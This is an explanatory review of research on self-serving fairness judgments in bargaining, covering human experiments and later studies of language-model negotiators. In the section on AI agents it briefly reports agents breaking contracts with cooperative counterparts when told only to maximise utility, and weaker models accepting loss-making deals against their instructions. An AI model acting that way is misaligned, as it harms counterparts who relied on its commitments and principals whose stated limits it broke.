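# Remedies for self-serving fairness judgments in bargaining, and whether they work on AI negotiators

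## How self-serving fairness judgments cause impasse

People who bargain over a wage, a debt or a lawsuit usually have an idea of what would be fair, and it tends to favor their own side. A self-serving fairness judgment is a view of what is fair that shifts toward the interest of the person or agent holding it. When both sides hold one, each may reject terms that the other sincerely thinks generous. The talks can then end in impasse, meaning that the sides reach no agreement even though some deal would have left both better off. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal.

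Since the 1990s, psychologists, economists and lawyers have tested several forms of debiasing, meaning deliberate steps to reduce a known bias. They have asked bargainers to list the weaknesses of their own case, warned them about the bias, had them judge the dispute before learning which side they were on, brought in neutral outsiders, and had the parties agree on a procedure first. People now also hand negotiations to language-model agents, which are AI systems built on large language models that act for a principal (the person or organisation they represent). Whether the same steps work on these agents is a newer question, and the answer depends partly on why the steps work on people.

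Impasse is puzzling because it is so wasteful. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, note that a lawsuit makes the two litigants jointly poorer the longer it runs. Litigants settle an estimated 95 percent of civil disputes before trial, and game theorists usually attribute the remaining impasses to private information. Each side knows its own costs and alternatives but not the other's, and holding out is a costly way to signal strength. Babcock and Loewenstein (2000), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review first published in 1997, object that researchers can rarely measure such uncertainty and that experiments have given the specific models little support. They argue instead that bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about what is fair, even when both have read the same file and know that they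 have.

A small questionnaire study by Messick and Sentis in 1979 had already found the bias. They asked people to name fair pay for ten hours of work when another person had received $25 for seven hours at the same task. Respondents who imagined working the ten hours themselves named $35.24 on average, almost the same hourly rate. Those who imagined working the seven hours named $30.29. Equal pay per hour and equal pay per person are both reasonable principles, and people leaned toward the one that favored them.

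### The accident case

Loewenstein and colleagues wanted a richer dispute, so they condensed the file of a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist sues a motorist who hit him from behind, claiming $100,000. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) describe the file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The crash took a split second at an intersection with poor sight lines, and nobody saw the collision itself. The defendant admits to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was impaired. The plaintiff may have been careless in entering the intersection, and under Texas law he recovers nothing if his negligence exceeded the defendant's. His claim for pain and suffering looks inflated beside the medical evidence. The researchers chose the case because there are respectable arguments both for awarding nothing and for awarding a large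 sum.

The experimenters randomly assigned each student to be plaintiff or defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages. They told the students that a judge had ruled on identical materials and that the ruling would bind any pair that failed to settle. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and stated a fair settlement. The award, which the students did not know, was $30,560. Stark and Milyavsky report that an expert in civil litigation actually set this figure, so the students' distance from it is a shaky measure of error. It is more useful to compare the two sides' answers with each other.

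Each pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate. Every five minutes both students submitted sealed offers. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the talks went on. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which reused the case to test a remedy, gives the example of a pair that settles at $40,000 after fifteen minutes. Each side has paid $10,000 in fees, so the plaintiff ends with $30,000 and the defendant with $50,000 of the $100,000 at stake. Students in that study earned points toward a course grade. Others played for cash, under terms described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of MIT lecture slides. The defendant started with $10, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, and a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. A pair that never settled paid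 $25,000 a side in fees. In cash, the defendant then paid the plaintiff $3.06 and each side lost $2.50, so the plaintiff kept 56 cents and fees took half of the original $10.

The 1993 experiment used 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *The New Settlement Tools*, give the averages by side:

| | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $38,953 | $24,426 | $14,527 |
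| Fair settlement | $37,028 | $19,318 | $17,709 |

Chance would very rarely produce gaps of this size (p = .0001 for both). The gap in predictions is close to half of the $30,560 award, and the gap in fair settlements is more than half. The two groups differed only in their assigned role, so this is role-induced bias, a shift in judgment caused by being put on one side. Pairs whose answers to either question were further apart bargained longer and reached impasse more often.

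Stark and Milyavsky gave the same file to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who acted as counsel for one side instead of as the litigants, and again found self-serving gaps in both judgments.

### Prediction, fair value and demand

Before bargaining, students answered two questions that are easy to confuse. One asked for a prediction of what an outside judge would award, and the other asked for a fair value, the amount they thought was just. Both differ from a demand, which is the amount a party asks for. A plaintiff can expect $30,000, think $40,000 is just and open at $80,000 without contradiction.

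In the 1993 averages, defendants expected the judge to award about $5,000 more than they thought fair, while plaintiffs expected slightly more than they thought fair. The original question blurred the difference between a fair amount and a predicted award somewhat, because it asked for a fair amount "from the vantage point of a neutral third party", which is close to asking for another prediction. Stark and Milyavsky changed the question to what the student would consider fair regardless of the judge's award.

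Experimenters can test a prediction for bias by comparing it with the actual award, and they can pay participants for accuracy. There is no external standard for a fair value, so researchers can detect bias in it only by comparing people who read the same facts from opposite sides. Demands alone are weak evidence of bias, because even an unbiased bargainer has reason to open high.

### When beliefs alone rule out a deal

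Predictions set a limit on what the parties can agree to, and the limit is easy to derive. Let P be the award the plaintiff predicts and D the award the defendant predicts. Let c be the legal fees each side would still save by settling now. A plaintiff who holds out expects to end up with P − c, and so gains from any settlement above that. A defendant who holds out expects to pay D + c, and so gains from any settlement below that. Some settlement suits both only if P − c is no larger than D + c, which rearranges to

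P − D ≤ 2c.

The two sides can settle only if the plaintiff's prediction exceeds the defendant's by no more than the total costs they can still avoid, which is 2c if each side's fees are c. The derivation assumes each side cares only about its own expected money. Parties who dislike risk would accept somewhat worse terms to avoid a judge, which widens the range of possible settlements a little.

In the control group of Babcock and colleagues' experiment, plaintiffs predicted a trial award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did. At the first exchange of offers, settling would save each side $25,000 in costs. The combined $50,000 exceeds the gap between the predictions and leaves a bargaining range of $28,217. Once settling would save only $5,000 a side, the combined $10,000 is less than half the gap, so no settlement looks better than trial to both parties.

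Under the rules of the game this happens quickly:

| Exchange of offers | Fees each side can still avoid | Largest gap in predictions that a deal can bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |

A pair with the average control-group gap still has a range of settlements both sides would accept at the third exchange, but no longer has one by the fourth. Fees the parties have already spent no longer give them a reason to avoid trial, so the pressure to settle falls as fees add up.

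Across both groups of that experiment, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. Even the larger gap is less than the $50,000 that a deal at the first exchange would have saved. Because $41,800 is an average, some of the ten pairs may never have had a deal that both sides should have preferred, on their own forecasts, to going before the judge. But the typical failed pair seems to have had such deals at the start and passed them up, and five minutes later none were left.

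### Why a fairness conviction can block a deal that the costs allow

The arithmetic above doesn't account for people refusing profitable offers because they consider them unfair. Under the 1993 averages and the fee schedule above, the average plaintiff gains at the first exchange from any settlement over $13,953, and the average defendant gains from paying anything under $49,426, a range more than $35,000 wide. But the plaintiff thinks $37,028 is fair and the defendant thinks $19,318 is. If each refuses anything worse than their own fair figure, no settlement is acceptable to both.

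Suppose the defendant offers $25,000 at the start and the plaintiff refuses it as unjust. She expects to net $13,953 if they never settle, so by her own forecast the refusal costs her about $11,000. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, explain that bargainers often care more about how their result compares with the other side's than about its absolute size, and are averse to settlements they consider inequitable. Loewenstein told Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often "incur a loss rather than take what they see as an unfair payoff".

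Few people are as rigid as that example, but the same conviction can do harm just by delaying agreement. Thompson and Loewenstein had 21 pairs of MBA students bargain over wages at a small steel firm, with a strike that became more expensive each day. Students on the union side judged $10.61 an hour fair and those on the management side $10.46, a difference of only 15 cents. Yet pairs with wider gaps had longer strikes. In a fitted line, each dollar of difference corresponded to 13.6 more strike days, so 15 cents corresponded to about two. The gaps accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length.

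Impasse is often more likely when more than one fairness rule is plausible. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The $20 player argued for 50 tickets each. The $5 player, on learning both prizes, argued for 80 tickets, which would equalise the two players' expected winnings. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew both prizes.

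Bargainers who disagree about fairness can still reach a deal, though. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with their fallback payoffs. The players dislike departures from the division they consider fair, and they may consider different divisions fair. A proposer who knows the responder's view offers just enough for him to accept. Talks can break down when the proposer is naive, meaning that she thinks her own standard is impartial and that the responder shares it. She may then underestimate the least he will accept and make an offer he rejects. On this account, the harm comes from not knowing that one's own view is biased. In the accident case, a plaintiff who thinks a low offer is a bluff has a reason to wait for a better one, and waiting closes the range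 of possible settlements.

### Does the bias cause impasse, or only accompany it?

Loewenstein and colleagues found that pairs that disagreed more settled less often. But the bias might not have caused the impasses, since stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and bargain hard. In 1995, the same four researchers addressed this by varying when students learned their role. They reported that students who learned it only after judging the case settled more often.

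Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlement was again less frequent when participants knew their role before reading the file, but the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares the original effect with a null model of no effect, shifted most of the credibility to the null. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless call the replication successful and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect they found under tight laboratory control. That reading is generous, because although the effect was in the same direction, its size in 1995 now looks like a poor guide to how much impasse the bias produces. The evidence that plaintiffs and defendants judge fairness differently is stronger than the evidence that removing this difference would settle many more cases.

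In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied real contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where both sides argue from salaries in "comparable" districts. They asked union heads and school board presidents across the state to list comparable districts. Unions listed higher-paying districts than boards did, and strikes were more common where the salary gap between the two lists was larger.

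These negotiators were professionals with their own money and schools at stake, so the result cannot be attributed to students playing a role. But the evidence is weaker in other ways. Autor notes that the answers may have been strategic, that a third factor might have caused both the lists and the strikes, and that nobody assigned the roles at random. On the first point, a union official who names wealthy districts in a survey may believe the comparison is fair or may only be repeating a bargaining demand.

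### Attention or motivation

Researchers have offered two explanations for the bias. The first is selective attention to favourable evidence. Someone who reads a file as the plaintiff looks for the plaintiff's arguments and so notices, remembers or believes more of them, possibly while trying hard to be accurate. The second is motivation. People want to believe that they are in the right, and this wish influences their judgment.

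Thompson and Loewenstein tested the first explanation with 180 people who played a teachers' union and a board of education. Some received a page of background events, which a separate group had rated as favouring neither side. The extra facts raised the amount the teachers thought fair from $25,122 to $25,273, while the board's view hardly changed. Participants later recalled an average of 4.18 facts favouring their own side and 3.52 favouring the other, but they rated both kinds as equally important. Thompson and Loewenstein tentatively concluded that selective recall best explained the results.

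Later work suggests that the bias arises at a different stage, when bargainers weigh the arguments. In the 1993 experiment, students recalled more arguments for their own side and also believed that a judge would find those arguments stronger. Hippel and Hoeppner found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role on settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein's review likewise traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. The stage matters for choosing a remedy. Thompson and Loewenstein reasoned that seeing the other side's facts again might help a bargainer who has forgotten them, but one who discounts them will discount them again, and more information may harden the disagreement.

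Motivation may still play a part, since a wish to be right could steer people's attention. Thompson and Loewenstein say that the two are hard to separate, though they cite one piece of evidence against a purely motivated account. Ross and Sicoly found that people overstate their share in bad events, such as starting marital arguments, as well as good ones, which is hard to explain as self-flattery. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students acting as prosecutor or defence counsel could earn 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling, and the money did not reduce their bias. This is evidence against deliberate posturing, but it does not show whether the students overlooked evidence without noticing or were influenced by wishes they were unaware of.

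The two explanations make different predictions about some remedies. If neglect is the cause, making people look at the evidence against them should narrow the gap between the two sides' judgments, which is how Babcock and colleagues interpret the success of their weakness-listing exercise. If wishful thinking is the cause, a bargainer can list every weakness and then explain each one away. Having people judge the case before they learn their role should work under either explanation, because they have no favourable evidence to look for and no stake to protect. The success of this remedy therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

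## Whether language-model negotiators show the bias and how often they fail to agree

Students who read the accident file as plaintiffs expected a larger award than students who read it as defendants. The same test would be easy to run on two copies of a language model. One would read the case file as the plaintiff's agent and the other as the defendant's, and each would state a predicted award and a fair settlement before they bargained. The available evidence comes from two related kinds of study. Some researchers gave a model a role or a stake and measured how its summaries or choices changed, without any bargaining. Others had models bargain and counted the deals. Neither kind of study can replace the other, because a biased agent may still settle and an unbiased one may fail to settle for reasons unrelated to fairness.

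### What a model does when it takes a side

The closest parallel to the accident case is a study of legal summaries. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal and half private-law. For each decision, the models wrote one summary with no assigned role, one as a judge, one as the prosecutor or plaintiff's attorney, and one as the defense or respondent's attorney.

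Two other models labeled each fact in a decision as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for one party (the defendant in criminal cases, the plaintiff in private ones) and checked which facts each summary included. The score is the share of favorable facts included minus the share of unfavorable ones. A score of 0.02 means a favorable fact was two percentage points more likely to appear than an unfavorable one.

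| Summary written for | Score, GPT-4o as scorer | Score, DeepSeek as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases: defense attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Criminal cases: prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Criminal cases: no role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Private cases: plaintiff's attorney | 0.022 | −0.019 |
| Private cases: respondent's attorney | 0.006 | −0.044 |
| Private cases: no role | 0.032 | −0.040 |

In all four comparisons between opposing lawyers, the party's own lawyer scores higher, but only by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Changing the models involved moved the scores by about that much or more. In three of the four comparisons, the summary with no role favored the party more than its own lawyer's summary did, so some of the lean does not come from the assigned side. Cho and colleagues suggest that an untailored summary may drift toward whoever is seeking relief or defending against a charge.

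Human readers saw a much sharper contrast. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged all the summaries o1 wrote as defense counsel favorable to the defense, but fewer than a fifth of those it wrote as prosecutor. Readers probably respond to emphasis and argument, which a count of included facts doesn't measure. The annotators agreed only moderately on criminal cases, and less on private ones.

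The main difficulty is that Cho and colleagues' prompts told the defense and private-law attorneys to argue for their client and refute the likely counterarguments, so the resulting summaries are weak evidence of how the model would judge the case if asked for an honest opinion. The prosecutor's prompt is more informative, because Swiss law requires prosecutors to weigh evidence on both sides and the prompt repeated that duty. Even so, the prosecutor summaries scored lower for the defense than the judge summaries did (0.001 against 0.026 with GPT-4o as scorer, 0.019 against 0.030 with DeepSeek). This hints at a small lean that the model was not told to adopt.

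In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 small division problems and directly asked each model for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem. In one example, three different divisions each follow a respectable principle, so an allocator with a stake could pick the principle that favors them most. Two people value three items at 45, 20 and 35, and at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets items one and three and the second gets item two, their payoffs are 80 and 40, the largest possible total. If the first gets only item one and the second gets the rest, the payoffs are 45 and 65, which is the best possible result for whoever ends up worse off. If the first gets item three, the second gets item one and nobody gets item two, the payoffs are equal at 35 each.

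To test for this, Hosseini and Khanna used two problems with the same structure. In one the decision-maker was an outsider, and in the other it was one of the recipients. People's answers in the original human study did not differ significantly between the two, but all four models' answers changed. The direction of the change was inconsistent. When the researchers moved a model from one recipient's place to another's, it sometimes favored itself and sometimes gave up value to benefit others. Having a stake therefore altered the judgment without reliably making it self-serving. (This is a separate matter from self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing above other writing.)

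People's indifference to their own stake here also suggests that the problems were a weak test of the bias found in the accident case. Every value was an explicit number, so there was no conflicting evidence to read selectively. GPT-4o's answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In one problem, 32.6 percent of people chose the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o produced it once in 100 tries. When GPT-4o could pick from a menu, it chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems. A researcher who asked two agents for a fair settlement in slightly different words could mistake the effect of the wording for role-induced bias.

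A role can also lead an agent to act against its own interest. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) ran a one-shot environmental policy game with four agents: an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for industry to pollute and nobody to intervene, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its action alone. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their identity and motives, and whether they saw the full payoff table.

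With the descriptions in place, the four small open models almost never reached the polluting outcome, even when the payoff table was in the prompt. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90 percent of runs. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it under any condition. The game involved no bargaining, and models this small are far less capable than frontier models. Still, the result suggests that an agent cast as a union official may act out the character its description evokes rather than judge fairness according to the union's interest.

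*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares agents directly with people. In the study, 400 pairs of agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, played a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each partner chose a place on a nine-step scale, where richer places carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint and split gains and losses equally. After each round, each agent rated from 0 to 1 how much of the credit for a harvest, or of the blame for an attack, was its own. On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame and agents claimed 0.031 more, so the agents showed the same egocentric bias at well under half the size.

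The agents were probably not posturing, because the split was equal whatever anyone said and claiming credit earned them nothing. But their judgments were only weakly connected to their conduct. People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff also showed less egocentric bias. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Remedies for self-serving fairness judgments assume that the judgment drives the bargaining. If a model's stated view of who deserves what does not predict how much it will concede, correcting the statement may not change its offers. Okada and colleagues tested only one model and used prompts to fix each agent's appetite for risk, which may have made the agents more rigid than people.

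### How often model agents fail to agree

In Babcock and colleagues' 1997 accident experiment, 10 of 49 student pairs never settled. Language-model agents that trade with each other fail to agree far less often.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The seller's cost was 30 a unit and the retail price was 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and without a deal both earned nothing. Copies of the same model reached a deal in 98.9 percent of 2,160 negotiations. The other 24 reached the round limit and were impasses in the strict sense, since a profitable contract always existed.

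Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, report nearly the same rate for newer models on a harder task. In their test suite, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate an eleven-week contract in ordinary language over up to 50 rounds. Only the customer knows its budget and how much it values each dish, and only the caterer knows its costs and the risks of spoilage and lost deliveries. If they fail to agree, both keep their starting capital. Across all pairings of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations.

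In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents bargained over purchases, food delivery, rides and apartments for up to 20 rounds. Between 0.6 and 8.2 percent of negotiations timed out, depending on the model.

A simulation of regulatory bargaining had the opposite result. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation over at most 15 turns. In one scenario, a capital markets authority negotiated limits on trading with two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group, with five issues open at once. On each turn, one agent read the last five public turns and its private brief, which listed its objectives and red lines. It then chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gave a short reason. Every prompt stated that the authority would decide whatever remained unresolved at the end. Of 315 runs without a structured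 memory, 314 ended with the authority deciding.

| Experiment | Parties | Turn limit | If there is no deal | Failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Buyer and seller | 10 rounds | Both earn nothing | 1.1% |
| Sajja and colleagues | Customer and supplier | 50 rounds | Both keep their starting capital | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | One or more buyers and sellers | 20 rounds | No trade | 0.6–8.2% timed out |
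| Andric, no structured memory | Authority and four interest groups | 15 turns | The authority decides | 99.7% |

The turn limits explain little of this difference. Liang and Xu's agents needed about three of ten rounds on average, and Liu and colleagues' agents stopped after three to seven of twenty. Andric's agents had far fewer moves each, but hand-coded agents using textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules. Fifteen turns were therefore enough to reach agreement.

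The consequences of not reaching a deal probably matter more. In the trading experiments, an agent that fails to agree forgoes the profit its prompt tells it to pursue. In the regulatory simulation, a party that holds out incurs no penalty and leaves the decision to the authority. Andric argues that the lack of a penalty cannot fully explain the failures to agree. DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on softened its positions in 93 percent of runs of one scenario but never closed a deal, and an agent simply waiting for the authority would have had no reason to soften. The hand-coded agents had the same penalty-free fallback and mostly agreed.

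The largest improvement came from having each agent fill in a private notebook before every move, recording its own concessions, the other parties' concessions, the current state, an assessment of its opponents and the open issues. With the notebook, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agents agreed in 43 of 45 runs, DeepSeek agents in 41 and GPT-4.1 agents in 32. Supplying the same notes ready-made did not help, nor did the models' built-in reasoning mode, which produced no agreements in 135 runs. Andric acknowledges that the notebook's headings draw attention to concessions and may have encouraged them. Self-serving fairness judgments did not cause these agents' failures, because most runs ended in agreement once the agents wrote down what each party had given up, with no change to anyone's view of what was just.

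The failed negotiations in Andric's scenarios also cannot strictly count as impasses, because the scenarios attach no payoffs to outcomes, so we can't tell whether a deal would have left every party better off. Outcomes were classified by the moves the agents chose, so parties who kept choosing "counter" counted as disagreeing even if their proposals grew similar.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models agreed in every negotiation and the weakest group in 96.8 percent. Private information appears to slow agreement without preventing it. Game theory predicts that fully rational bargainers in their setting would settle after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. When the models were told that each round of delay would cost more, they settled sooner but about as often.

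These high agreement rates are weak evidence that models lack the bias. The trading agents received private numbers, such as a cost or a budget, rather than a shared file of disputed facts that each side could interpret in its own favor. A negotiation over catering prices also offers fewer competing fairness rules than a lawsuit over a road accident. A fair test of whether the bias causes impasse in models needs to give both agents the same contested facts and impose a real penalty for failing to settle.

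### False agreement

Another weakness of counting deals is that the count includes false agreements, in which a party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than walking away. An agent that accepted any offer would avoid every impasse and rank first by number of deals.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a benchmark, TERMS-Bench, that separates the two errors. A tested model bargains over one price with a simulated counterpart whose limits the researchers know. Let B be the most the buyer can pay without losing and S the least the seller can accept. If B is greater than S, there is a bargaining range and the agent ought to close a deal. If B is less than S, no price suits both sides, because at any price p the buyer gains B − p, the seller gains p − S, and the two gains add up to B − S, which is negative. At least one side must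 lose. The benchmark's false-agreement rate is

false-agreement rate = (deals made when B < S) / (all negotiations where B < S).

The measure excludes false agreements made when a good deal was available, such as a buyer paying 120 for something worth 100 to her when the seller would have taken 80.

For example, suppose an agent negotiates ten purchases of an item worth 100 to its principal. Eight sellers would accept anything above 80, and two need at least 130. Agent A closes all ten deals, paying 90 to each of the eight and 135 to each of the two. Agent B buys from seven of the eight cheaper sellers at 90, fails to agree with the eighth because it bargains clumsily, and walks away from the two expensive sellers.

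| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 70% |
| Deals where no price suited both sides | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Principal's total gain | 8 × 10 − 2 × 35 = 10 | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| Gain to both sides together | 8 × 20 − 2 × 30 = 100 | 7 × 20 = 140 |

Agent A has the perfect deal rate and earns its principal a seventh as much.

In TERMS-Bench, twelve of the thirteen models never made a false agreement in the 600 negotiations where no deal was possible. The thirteenth, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so once (0.17 percent). The simulated counterpart never goes past its own limit, so a false agreement requires the tested model to break a limit that its prompt states as a number, which current models rarely do.

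Language-model negotiators do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what a contract is worth. In ContractSim, 15.1 percent of contracts did not benefit both sides, assuming each side kept its promises. These contracts were concentrated in the two environments with the most uncertainty about prices and losses. In one of them, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple hand-coded negotiator showed that such contracts were possible there without either side disclosing its private information.

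Liang and Xu found the same kind of failure among weaker models. Their prompts told both agents to reject any offer with a negative profit, yet the weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2 percent of negotiations. For example, a seller whose units cost 30 each would lose 100 by agreeing to supply 50 of them for 1,400. The middle group accepted loss-making contracts in 0.6 percent of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. The weakest group's agreement rate of 96.8 percent does not show these losses.

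Agents that reach agreement can still get poor deals. In TERMS-Bench negotiations where a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached one 99.9 percent of the time and captured 52 percent of the available gain for its side, counting failed negotiations as zero. GLM-5.1 reached a deal 95.1 percent of the time but captured 69 percent. A simple program that moved 30 percent of the way to its limit with each new offer matched Doubao's deal rate and captured 39 percent. Liu and colleagues tested agents on contracts with several terms, such as price, delivery time and return policy. The agents secured on average only 57 to 67 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, because they missed exchanges in which each side gives way on what it values less.

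A debiasing prompt that makes an agent more conciliatory will usually raise its deal rate, but some of the new deals may be ones it should have refused. To tell whether the prompt improved the outcomes, a researcher needs to know what each side gained relative to no deal.

### Where a model's partisan judgment could come from

If a model forecasts a higher award when it represents the plaintiff than when it represents the defendant, the gap could have at least three sources, and the right response differs for each.

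The simplest explanation is that the model is following its instructions. The prompt says that it is the plaintiff's lawyer, and lawyers argue for their clients, so it writes a forecast that favors the plaintiff. If this is the whole explanation, the gap should shrink sharply when the model is asked separately and confidentially for its most accurate estimate and told that the other side will never see it. The summaries that Cho and colleagues collected cannot be used to test this, because most of their lawyers' prompts demanded advocacy and nobody asked the model for its own estimate afterwards.

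Other experiments show how much instructions affect agents' behavior. When Sajja and colleagues told agents only to maximize their utility, the agents broke contracts with cooperative counterparts in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and role. Prompts that prohibited this or added institutional incentives, such as repeated dealings, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience figures in the prompt accounted for 90 percent of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were divided. Both results concern behavior, and a model that drops a selfish tactic when told to may still have a biased estimate of what a judge would award.

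A second possible source of the bias is imitation. Language models are first trained to predict human text, including legal briefs, opinion columns and accounts of strikes, so a model might reproduce the biased reasoning of human plaintiffs as well as their arguments. If so, the word "plaintiff" alone should bias the forecast, even when the prompt asks for accuracy and gives the model no stake in the outcome. Neutral labels such as "party one" should weaken the bias, and the bias should resemble that of humans in its details.

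So far the models resemble people only partly. Okada and colleagues' agents claimed more credit than blame, as people do. But people who chose riskier places than their partner accepted more responsibility especially after an attack, while for the agents the riskier choice counted for more after a success. In Hosseini and Khanna's division problems, having a stake changed the models' answers but not people's, which is hard to explain as copying human behavior. The prosecutor summaries are easier to explain as imitation, because they leaned slightly the way prosecutors are known to lean even though the prompt asked for balance.

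The remaining possible source of the bias is training for bargaining profit. Developers can reward a model for the money it makes in simulated negotiations, and the model might learn that confident, one-sided estimates of its case lead to better terms. If so, the bias should grow as training proceeds and favor whichever side the model represents, even when that side's label is meaningless. The clearest evidence would come from testing one model before and after such training with the same case file and prompts, which none of the experiments described here did.

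Liang and Xu found that models given identical prompts bargain differently, a difference that must come from how their developers built them. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer took on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. This is poor evidence that models generally favor their own side, because when Alibaba's Qwen takes 70 percent as the buyer, a copy of it settles for 30 percent as the seller. If profit training had taught the model to favor whichever side it was on, both copies should have pushed equally hard. The split looks more like a habit tied to the role of buyer or seller, which could come from the text a model learned from or from later training. Researchers who keep the roles fixed could easily mistake such a habit for self-serving judgment.

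## Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Whatever makes a forecast partisan, one easy remedy to try is what psychologists call a consider-the-opposite prompt, which asks people to write down reasons why their own view may be wrong. Such prompts had a good record by the 1990s. In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were less overconfident about their predictions after listing counterarguments. Other researchers used similar exercises against hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, and against beliefs that outlast the evidence for them. Babcock and colleagues, who summarise this work, note that merely telling people about a bias had poor results by comparison. They adapted the exercise to the accident case.

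### The 1997 experiment

The 98 participants were MBA students, 70 at the University of Chicago and 28 at the University of Pennsylvania, who bargained in 49 pairs. Each student learned a role and read the file. In 23 of the pairs, both students then received a short text. It explained that disputants often overlook the weak points of their own case, so when the judge rules, plaintiffs tend to receive less than they expected and defendants tend to pay more. The text ended with a request that each student list the weaknesses in their own case. Nobody showed the lists to the other side. The students in both groups then made their two judgments and bargained as usual.

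| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that never settled | 9 (35%) | 1 (4%) |
| Average number of exchanges of offers | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Listing weaknesses cut legal costs in half, mostly by preventing impasses, which would have sent pairs to the judge. In Babcock and colleagues' graphs, an impasse counts as seven exchanges of offers. If their averages do the same, the pairs that settled took about 2.5 exchanges without the list and 2.2 with it, so the list hardly sped up pairs that would have settled anyway.

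The bargaining range gives one explanation. The fee schedule implies that the average pair without the list had no room left to settle by the fourth exchange of offers. The average pair in the list group, with a gap of $4,676, still had room at the fifth, so it had two more chances to agree.

The standard errors that Babcock and colleagues report imply that the gaps varied more among pairs who made lists (a standard deviation of about $29,000) than among pairs who did not (about $20,000). Many pairs who made lists still disagreed widely about the award, but the defendant now expected the larger award about as often as the plaintiff did. Disagreement narrows the bargaining range only when the plaintiff expects a larger award than the defendant does. If the defendant expects to lose $50,000 and the plaintiff expects to win $20,000, they should settle easily, even though they disagree as much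 as a pair with the opposite forecasts.

Even so, some pairs in the list group must have had a plaintiff who expected far more than the defendant did, and all but one pair settled. Among pairs who made no list, wider gaps in expectations went with longer bargaining, but Babcock and colleagues found no such relationship in the list group. They conclude that the exercise also weakened the effect of any disagreement that remained. They do not explain how, but a student who has just written down four weaknesses in their own case may hold the same forecast with less confidence, and so be more willing to pay to avoid a ruling.

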